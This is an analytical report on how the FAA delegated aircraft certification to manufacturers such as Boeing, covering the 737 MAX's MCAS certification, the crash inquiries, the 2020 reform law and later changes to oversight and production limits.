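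Am ending an existing certificate saves reviewers a lot of work, as standard reactor designs did for the NRC. The danger is that assumptions from an early model survive a long series of changes. The Special Committee defended amended certificates but found that the FAA gave too little guidance on how a change interacts with other systems and the crew.

### Designees before 2005

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the use of private inspectors to at least 1927. In the 1940s the agency's predecessor began appointing "designated engineering representatives", who could make certain findings for the government. Some were consultants and others worked for the manufacturer whose designs they examined. People and companies with this authority are called "designees".

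In 1956 the government first delegated certification work to a manufacturer instead of named individuals. The programme covered small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and was meant to supplement the agency's limited staff while the industry was growing quickly. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA, confirmed the power to delegate. In the 1960s the FAA let the engineering staff of approved repair stations certify aircraft modifications because it wanted to reduce delays in its own approvals.

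Some members of Congress were uneasy about delegation, but Congress left the system alone. In 1973 Representative Jack Brooks said it appeared that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The FAA's head replied that the 1958 act had recognised a practical need for private expertise. The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said the problems his agency had seen were isolated and generally came from how the FAA ran the system rather than from delegation itself.

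### What the 2005 rule changed

By 2005 the FAA had several programmes for delegating work to organisations, which it replaced with a single one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which sets up a unit of at least two people to do the work. Boeing had used individual designees since the 707 in the 1950s, and it used earlier forms of organisational delegation for the 777-300ER in the early 2000s. It moved to an ODA in 2009.

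The new rule and GAO's *FAA Needs to Strengthen the Management of Its Designee Programs* (2004) together show how an engineer's position changed:

| | Individual engineering designee | Engineer in an ODA unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the engineer | A local FAA panel, usually for a year | The company, with FAA review until the company proves it can select qualified people |
| Who holds the FAA's authorisation | The engineer | The company |
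| Who supervises the work | The FAA, which must watch the engineer at work every year | The company's unit, which an FAA team audits in detail every two years |
| Whom the engineer deals with | An adviser at the FAA | Managers in the unit, who deal with the FAA |
| Who pays the engineer | The employer, or clients | The employer |

Boeing had always paid its engineers, so their conflict of interest was not new, but they lost their personal appointments from the FAA and a regular contact there. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after two fatal crashes, explains that Boeing's managers and advisers now stood between the engineers and the FAA's specialists. One aim was to reduce the number of questions those specialists had to answer. An engineer who had worked under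 both systems told the Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check "is no longer there."

The old check had limits too. In one case the FAA began to worry about a designee's work in 1997 but did not end the appointment until January 2001.

As safeguards, the 2005 rule barred companies from interfering with their units and let the FAA restrict or withdraw an authorisation at any time. But withdrawing a large manufacturer's authorisation would return to the FAA all the work it had delegated to that company for lack of staff, so the threat is less credible than the threat to remove one engineer.

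The FAA insisted that the programme was not "self-certification". It still wrote the regulations, granted exemptions, decided how to judge unproven technology and issued the type certificate. But it declined a request to list the functions it could never delegate, and the final rule allowed it to delegate anything the law permitted.

Of the 36 organisations and people who commented on the proposal, 11 generally supported it and 14 opposed it. The opponents included two unions that represented FAA staff. Some thought the agency should hire more inspectors instead, and one predicted that supervising systems instead of technical work would reduce safety over time. Boeing and other manufacturers wanted the proposal to go further and objected to any FAA review of individual unit members, which they said contradicted the idea of overseeing the whole organisation. GAMA (2005), the trade association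 for makers of smaller aircraft, called the final rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry".

### The case for using the industry's engineers

The FAA's main argument was that its workload was growing faster than its resources. In the 2005 rule, it cited a 1993 GAO finding that certification work had increased fivefold in 50 years. By 2004, according to GAO, about 13,600 designees carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities, while the FAA had 4,100 inspection staff.

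Those totals cover much more than aircraft design. Nearly 5,000 of the designees were doctors who examined pilots, and many others tested pilots and mechanics. About 4,450 worked under the office that certifies aircraft, including 2,725 engineering representatives. The 90% figure counts a routine inspection and a difficult engineering judgement as one activity each, and the FAA kept many of the difficult ones, so the figure doesn't show that the FAA would have had ten times as much work without designees.

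Delegation also moved the cost off the FAA's budget, because employers or clients paid the designees. The FAA expected companies with an ODA to bear most of the programme's costs and perhaps pass them on to customers. It offered to keep doing approvals directly for anyone who preferred, but thought many would pay for faster approvals. Boeing officials told GAO that designees had shortened certification times and made it easier to schedule work.

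The third argument for delegation is that people who design aircraft every day understand the latest technology, while engineers who leave industry for the FAA can fall behind. Of the 62 aviation experts GAO surveyed, 46 rated access to outside expertise as a great or very great strength of the system.

The argument about money supports user fees just as well, since the FDA used them to expand its own staff. Only the argument about knowledge favours leaving the reviewers inside the company. But the FAA needs people with much of the same knowledge to judge whether a company's engineers have made the right finding.

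The Special Committee concluded that, without delegation or many more technical staff, the FAA would "suppress industry under a regulatory backlog". This prediction is plausible but untested, since the FAA has never worked without designees. From 2013 to 2017 the FAA's certification service issued more than 17,000 design and parts approvals, or about 3,500 a year. It had roughly 1,340 staff in 2020, and they also had to write standards and monitor aircraft already in service.

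### The office that oversaw Boeing

Delegation reduces the number of reviewers the FAA needs, but the agency also needs staff to supervise the companies it authorises. The FAA recognised this in 2005, when it told applicants that each field office's ability to authorise new companies would depend on how many it already oversaw. A shortage of FAA staff could therefore limit delegation as well as direct review.

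The best staffing figures for Boeing come from 2019 and 2020, after the period in which the system took shape. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites two counts of the FAA office in Seattle that oversaw the company:

| | International review panel, October 2019 | Transportation Department's inspector general, June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAA staff in the office | 45 | 42 |
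| Of whom engineers | 24 | 23 |
| People in Boeing's ODA unit | 1,500 | about 1,500 |

The Special Committee gives a slightly lower total of 1,399 unit members, with 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. These figures imply more than 30 unit members for each FAA employee and about 42 engineering members for each FAA engineer.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that oversight was inadequate, because supervisors can check a sample of findings and the Seattle office could call on flight-test and other specialists elsewhere in the FAA. But its engineers also had to review the work the FAA had not delegated. The international panel found that only six of the 24 were senior, that each Boeing aircraft programme had two technical staff, and that some of them were new engineers with little certification experience. It concluded that there might not be enough of them to both oversee the delegated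 work and review the rest.

### Warnings from auditors and pressure from Congress

GAO had already found in 2004 that the FAA supervised its designees inconsistently. In seven years the FAA had evaluated six of its 18 designee programmes. It planned to evaluate two more and said it lacked the resources for the other ten. Its databases had incomplete information on designees' performance. Staff had little time for oversight because of their other work, and the FAA did not require all of them to take refresher training.

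The office responsible for aircraft design evaluated five of its six programmes between 1997 and 2000, a better record than for aviation as a whole. One evaluation, after the 1998 crash of Swissair Flight 111 that killed 229 people, examined companies authorised to approve aircraft modifications. It recommended that the FAA regularly assess whether its oversight policies for these companies worked. Four years later, the FAA had not set up a process for doing so.

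GAO wanted the FAA to evaluate every programme and keep better records. It did not recommend less delegation, and it did not find that weak oversight had caused specific safety problems. In a rule issued a year later, the FAA stated that delegated organisations' approvals were as good as its own. They may have been, but the FAA had incomplete data with which to check. In testimony in November 2005, GAO again criticised the lack of requirements for evaluating designee programmes, while acknowledging the industry's "extraordinary safety record".

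In November 2011 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers for their new enforcement duties under the ODA programme. Some offices had not kept track of ODA staff who performed poorly, or had not dealt with them. The inspector general also noted that the new system had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the individuals who did work on its behalf. The FAA had therefore given up some of this control before preparing its staff to supervise organisations.

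Congress, however, wanted companies to have a larger role in certification. In 2003 it had told the FAA to plan a system in which qualified design companies would hold their own certificates instead of a delegation. A certificate would have been harder to take away because the FAA would have had to follow a more formal process. In 2012, a few months after the inspector general's report, Congress passed a law instructing the FAA to expand its use of delegation.

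The same law required the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. That April, the FAA set up an advisory committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The committee reported in May, and the FAA used its recommendations to improve and expand the ODA programme. The law made it harder for the FAA to respond to the inspector general's concerns by delegating less.

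### The safety record under delegation

American airlines became much safer while designees did most of the certification work. According to the Special Committee, deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. From 2010 to 2018, only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, though the airlines operated more than ten million flights a year. Canada and the European Union also delegate certification work.

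This is good evidence that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation caused the improvement, since training, maintenance, air traffic control and technology also got better. It is also of little use for judging the ODA programme, because most aircraft in service during those years had been approved under earlier arrangements.

The figures also cover American airlines rather than American-designed aircraft. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in fiscal 2019, but they barely affect the American rate for that year because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. A fault in an American design can therefore kill hundreds of people with little effect on the safety record that defenders of delegation cite.

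The first serious trouble with an aircraft that Boeing had certified through its ODA came in January 2013, when the FAA grounded the 787 for three and a half months after lithium batteries caught fire on two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated one of the fires and found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure partly blamed weak FAA oversight, but accepted that the ODA programme did not explain all of the 787's problems.

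## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2012–2020

When Boeing's 787 returned to service in April 2013, the FAA was already reviewing another Boeing aircraft, the 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, after an automatic system that the pilots knew little about forced the planes' noses down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

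### An old design with new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its engines would be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. But American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned in the spring of 2011 that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing decided to save time and money by putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. On 27 January 2012 it applied to amend the 737's existing certificate.

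Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The MAX's chief engineer told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computer-based check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

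The FAA decided in July 2012 that the MAX was a significant change from earlier models. Boeing nevertheless obtained an exception from current regulations for the crew-alerting system, which helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings. Every other Boeing airliner then on sale had the system. Boeing staff had planned in an internal presentation to argue that complying would cost too much for the gain in safety, and the FAA accepted the argument.

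### How MCAS worked

The new engines were too big for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could cause a stall, where the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

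MCAS acted on readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut off electrical power to the stabiliser controls.

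The design therefore depended on pilots recognising a malfunction quickly. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". A test pilot would probably react faster than an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS, though one trial doesn't show how long a typical pilot needs. Boeing recorded the simulator result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

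Boeing nevertheless did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a designation that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. The FAA did not classify it that way either, and its acting head acknowledged this failure in May 2019. Boeing staff had agreed at a meeting in June 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". This seems to have worked, since the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not treat MCAS as an area of emphasis because Boeing had presented it as a modification of speed trim, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

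### The 2016 redesign and who knew about it

In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed so that the MAX would meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved the change. Teal later told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised.

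Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. The inspector general found that Boeing also sent the FAA no documents detailing the change (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). Some FAA staff knew about it anyway because they took part in flight tests.

The table shows what reached the FAA at each step. It draws on the House investigation and, for the redesign, on the inspector general's findings. An "authorised representative" is a Boeing employee who made compliance findings for the FAA.

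| Date | Event | Who knew or approved at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | Test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond | At least four authorised representatives, among others | Investigators found no sign that anyone reported it |
| June 2013 | Boeing decides to present MCAS as part of speed trim | Staff at the meeting, including a representative who agreed | Investigators found no sign that the representative reported it |
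| March 2016 | Boeing makes MCAS more powerful | Leverkuhn and Teal approved | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers did not |
| March 2016 | Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The chief technical pilot sent the request | Officials agreed without knowing about the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | Test pilots and other colleagues dismissed them | The representative did not report them |
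| August 2016 | FAA decides that simulator training is unnecessary | Boeing had been promising this publicly since 2014 | FAA gave provisional approval |
| March 2017 | FAA certifies the MAX | | FAA issued the amended certificate |

Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the manual within hours of approving the more powerful version. House investigators could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions.

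In December 2015 an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. In June 2016 another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague answered that it probably wasn't, except that a pilot countering MCAS could end up with the stabiliser far out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Boeing therefore had staff with the expertise to spot the danger, but their questions did not lead to an adequate design change.

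### How much of the work the FAA delegated

Boeing and the FAA divided the certification of the MAX into plans, each covering part of the aircraft. By the inspector general's count, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The number it kept fell from 59 to 12. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process counted 35 of 93 plans as delegated at the start, but in both counts the FAA initially kept more than 60% of the plans.

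Some plans matter much more than others, so these figures don't measure how much risk the FAA handed over. The Special Committee explains that the division changed as the FAA became more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. Delegating more makes sense once the difficult questions have answers, but the delegated plans included the ones for flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The count of 79 dates from eight months after the redesign, which the FAA's key certification engineers still did not know about, so their confidence in MCAS rested partly on an outdated description of it.

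Boeing's schedule may also have influenced the division of work. FAA specialists interviewed for *Delegated to Boeing*, a press investigation, recalled that managers had prodded them to speed up. The MAX was then nine months behind the A320neo.

### Undue pressure at Boeing and the FAA

Before it certified the MAX, the FAA had reason to worry about the independence of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle enforcement cases about manufacturing and quality problems on several aircraft. The FAA had found that some of these employees were representing Boeing instead. Under the settlement, the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit could no longer advocate for the company.

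In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House investigators. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, and people who had experienced it may have been more likely to reply. But Boeing ran the survey itself, nearly two years before the first crash, so hindsight did not influence the answers.

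FAA managers also sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists in two disputes, one about the MAX's rudder cable and the other about lightning protection on the 787. In both, the specialists thought Boeing's design was potentially unsafe and did not comply with the regulations. Managers have to settle technical disagreements somehow, and neither issue caused the MAX crashes. Still, the two cases show that bringing certification work back inside the FAA would not fully protect it from a manufacturer's influence. In a survey of the agency's certification staff in early 2020, 56% thought outside influence was too strong and was affecting safety, though the crashes may have shaped their answers.

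FAA unions warned the agency in February 2017, a month before it certified the MAX. They said the office overseeing Boeing concentrated on meeting the company's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. They also objected to a plan to shift engineers from checking designs before approval to auditing them afterwards, because an audit months or years later was unlikely to find an unsafe feature.

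### The first crash

The MAX entered service in May 2017. In August Boeing discovered that a warning light, meant to alert pilots when the two angle sensors gave different readings, did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. An authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the first crash.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew used the two switches to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

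The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to raise it. After 13 minutes Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Some commentators blamed Lion Air, which had a poor safety record. Better maintenance or a fuller log entry might have saved the aircraft. But both pilots were experienced on the 737, with more than 4,000 hours each, and their manual did not mention MCAS. The Los Angeles Times cites sources who said that Lion Air had wanted simulator training for its MAX pilots and that Boeing had talked the airline out of it.

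### The decision to keep the MAX flying

In early November 2018 Boeing and the FAA warned pilots that a faulty sensor could cause the nose to pitch down, but neither warning named MCAS. The FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to up to 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

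The FAA's decision is easier to understand if the estimate is converted into a risk for the next few months. Suppose the fleet's lifetime is 30 years and the risk is spread evenly. Fifteen crashes would then be one every two years, and the chance of at least one in the 19 weeks between the two actual crashes would be

1 − e^(−0.5 × 19/52) ≈ 17%

A realistic estimate for those weeks would have been much lower, because only about 250 of the more than 3,600 aircraft on order were in service at the time of the first crash. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, the chance falls to about 1%. So the FAA could have believed a second crash was unlikely before Boeing finished the repair. But this reasoning depends on the estimate being right, and after the first crash the FAA was still learning how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

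In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. It had also not tested in a simulator how a combination of failures and warnings would affect the crew. In a draft report of February 2019, the FAA's Boeing office did not treat any of this as a breach of the regulations. Boeing meanwhile proposed training pilots on the corrected MCAS with written material alone. On 1 March the FAA replied that this might not be enough.

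Nine days later Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS, which activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that December that he was not familiar with the details of the agency's estimate of 15 crashes.

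### The grounding and return to service

The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), and ended in November 2020. Boeing had to rewrite the MCAS software. The FAA's review of the corrected aircraft (2021) lists the use of a single angle sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. Boeing's staff had raised both problems before the FAA certified the MAX.

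The second review also had problems. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Intense public attention and extra scrutiny during the review did not remove the manufacturer's influence.

By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training.

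### What the inquiries concluded

Several groups investigated how the FAA came to approve the MAX. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings first, in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a factual timeline and followed it with an audit in February 2021.

| Inquiry | Who carried it out | Main conclusion | View of delegation to Boeing |
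| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities | The FAA knew too little about MCAS and did not assess it as a whole | Too few FAA specialists, and signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | Five experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary | The certification system is effective but needs adjusting | Worth keeping |
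| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff | Boeing made bad assumptions and withheld information, and the FAA failed to oversee it | Excessive, and a source of conflicts of interest |
| Inspector general, February 2021 | The Transportation Department's auditors | Boeing and the FAA followed the process, but its weaknesses led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS | Boeing's representatives are not independent enough |

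The inquiries reached different conclusions partly because they had different tasks. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative and said its job was not to find fault. It spoke to FAA and Boeing staff but, unlike the House investigators, did not search Boeing's records, so its report is weaker evidence about who withheld information. The House investigators had the best access to internal documents, and their report is the most openly critical. They examined only Boeing's ODA unit, however, so their report provides little evidence about delegation to other manufacturers. The international panel's criticism of the FAA is more credible because the FAA commissioned the review and took part in it.

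Although their conclusions differ, the inquiries all found that at least some of the conduct they examined complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and the international panel found that they had followed the rule for changed versions of an aircraft. The House investigators accepted that representatives who kept concerns from the FAA had not always broken its rules. For example, Boeing was not required to report the ten-second test. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore have left some of the most important gaps open.

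### Did Boeing hide the problem?

Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the international panel thought Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. The minutes of the 2013 meeting are the best evidence that some of this failure was deliberate, because they record a commercial reason for playing down the system. Boeing also had a strong financial motive to avoid simulator training.

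Concealment is only a partial explanation. Boeing had briefly mentioned MCAS to the FAA in a list of changes in June 2012, and the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version. Teal approved that version without knowing how it worked, so he could not have been hiding its main weaknesses. Concealment is also a poor explanation for the second crash, because by December 2018 the FAA knew what MCAS could do, knew that Boeing's analysis had gaps, and had estimated that many more people could die.

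The Transportation Department gave a milder explanation. It said that poor communication between the FAA and Boeing had hampered certification, according to The National's *Boeing concealed key 737 Max design changes from US regulator, report says*. The department is responsible for the FAA, so it had an interest in this account, but the evidence partly supports it. Knowledge of MCAS was scattered among test pilots, engineers, managers and several FAA offices. Reuters quotes the international panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Boeing's decision to describe MCAS as part of speed trim probably made this worse, since it gave FAA staff less reason to ask for a full account of the system.

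### Would a new certificate have helped?

The Special Committee asked a wide range of people whether a new certificate instead of an amended one would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and reported that all the experts said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect" because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features such as the crew-alerting system.

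The experts are probably right about MCAS. It was a new function, so the FAA had to review it under either procedure, and a new certificate would not have made Boeing submit the missing documents about the redesign. But the experts overlook Boeing's incentives. A completely new aircraft would have needed the modern alerting system, and its pilots would presumably have needed simulator training with or without MCAS. Boeing would then have had much less reason to play down MCAS.

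The international panel also found that the rule for changed versions can let reviewers miss how several small changes combine, including their effect on the pilots. The Special Committee had a similar concern, so the two inquiries were closer on this point than their general conclusions suggest. The inspector general recommended updating the rule and still lists that recommendation as open.

### Delegation or a shortage of FAA staff?

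FAA employees made several of the worst decisions themselves. They granted the exception for the alerting system, agreed to take MCAS out of the manual and kept the MAX flying after the first crash. Delegation did not create the flaw in MCAS, but it made it easier for warnings to stay inside Boeing. The representative who raised concerns in June 2016 was acting for the FAA but did not tell it about them. Under the older system, an individual designee had an adviser at the FAA and might have mentioned the problem, though nobody can know. A duty to report safety concerns to the FAA would have addressed this failure directly, without ending delegation.

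The evidence that the FAA was overstretched is fairly strong. The international panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they did not know enough about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It also concluded that the FAA was too little involved to assess Boeing's plans for certifying the system (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). In 2021, the inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office still struggled to combine certification work with oversight.

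More engineers could have examined MCAS more closely and might have connected what the flight-test staff knew with what the certification staff had approved. But they would have had to know that MCAS needed attention, and Boeing had described it as a minor addition. Extra staff would also have made little difference where managers overruled specialists who had already done the work.

If the FAA was short of reviewers, the shortage reduced how much the government knew about the aircraft it was approving, which was much harder to notice than a backlog. Other agencies in this position have built up backlogs, but the FAA could keep to the schedule by delegating more plans to Boeing. Certification of the MAX took just over five years, at the fast end of the usual range of five to eight.

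## Aircraft certification since the 2020 reform law

In December 2020, a month after the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but restored some of the control over companies' certification units that the FAA had given up in 2005. It also required manufacturers to disclose more about their designs.

### What the law changed

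The 2005 rule let a company that had proved itself choose the members of its ODA unit. The United States Code now requires the FAA to approve anyone an aircraft designer has selected for this work since January 2022. According to the House committee's summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, the FAA must also appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with unit members throughout a project. This restores something like the regular FAA contact that individual designees used to have.

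Approving reviewers could create its own backlog, so Congress allowed the FAA to let a new reviewer work for up to 30 days while it considers the application, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the code. The company must first have a safety management system (company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks) and satisfy the FAA that decisions by reviewers awaiting approval will be reliable.

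If a system can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, Section 105 requires the manufacturer to tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail. Boeing failed to send this kind of information about MCAS. Section 106 limits delegation for features whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, including new and unusual ones. Except for routine tasks, the FAA can't delegate findings on such a feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. For MCAS, FAA staff would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

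The 2005 rule already barred companies from interfering with their units, and the 2020 law made interference unlawful by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that interference includes undue pressure and giving unit members work unrelated to certification. According to CustomsMobile's notes on the code, Congress also repealed an instruction that the FAA "delegate fully", with some exceptions, the functions listed in a company's approved manual. Congress had enacted that instruction in October 2018, less than a month before the first MAX crash.

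These changes gave FAA staff more work. They had to vet unit members, advise them, read the new disclosures, check assumptions about pilots and judge whether safety management systems worked. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, so if a tenth left each year, the FAA would need to vet about 100 replacements. That paperwork is manageable, but the technical checks are harder to staff because they need experienced specialists in flight controls and human behaviour. The FAA had assigned too few of these specialists to the original MAX.

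### The expert panel of 2024

The act also ordered an expert panel review of companies whose units certify large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel first met in March 2023. Its members included two NASA specialists and several FAA employees, one of whom managed the office that oversaw Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and held more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in February 2024 with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

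In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its ODA unit from its design engineers and business divisions. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for retaliation against unit members but not eliminated them. Managers could still affect a member's salary or place in the furlough ranking, which helps decide who loses work in a downturn. Some unit members said their bosses had begun to treat them differently or given them assignments they had not asked for. Others had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

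Staff outside the unit had similar worries. Many doubted that Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, would keep them anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. Managers might even have to investigate complaints from within their own chain of command.

This is good evidence that the conditions for undue pressure survived the reform, but weak evidence of how often pressure occurred. The report doesn't count the unit members who had experienced retaliation, so there is no figure to compare with the 39% who reported undue pressure in Boeing's 2016 survey. Some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the new protections worked, Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded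 that the company wasn't monitoring the protections.

FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. These cases resemble the disputes over the MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection, and the new protections for unit members do nothing to prevent them. FAA employees also sometimes asked unit members to report on matters outside their authorised role, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, apparently using them as extra inspectors.

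Of the 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. None proposed ending delegation. *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (FAA, 2024) reports that the FAA agreed with all 53 in September 2024 and said it was tracking the completion of each one.

### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024, while the experts were finishing their report, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. According to Fortune (2024), investigators found that bolts meant to help hold the plug in place had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Closer review of the design would not have caught this fault, because it came from how Boeing had built one aircraft.

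The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. A production cap slows a manufacturer directly, unlike permit review, which does so only if reviewers fall behind. A cap also takes few staff to enforce, and the regulator can relax it in steps. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, 21 months after the blowout (Yamat and Funk 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). By the summer of 2026 the limit had reached 47.

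### Certificates for individual aircraft

News reports that Boeing can again "self-certify" its aircraft refer to airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, not to the type certificates that approve designs.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. The FAA had enough staff to impose this penalty, which mainly required inspectors, but not to withdraw Boeing's whole authorisation, which would have required more of the scarcer engineers who review designs.

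Having FAA inspectors issue every MAX certificate did not prevent the door-plug accident. They must have approved the Alaska aircraft with its bolts missing, a fault that is hard to see once the cabin is complete. The case for putting inspectors on the factory floor is therefore stronger than the case for having them sign the final certificate.

The FAA (2025) used this argument when it returned part of the authority to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, which freed inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates from the following Monday, because eight months of data had shown comparable findings whether Boeing or the FAA did the work.

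Alternating weeks allowed a fairly good comparison, since there is little reason for aircraft finished in one week to differ from those finished in the next. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs. The findings would also likely be comparable if a final inspection catches few serious faults no matter who does it.

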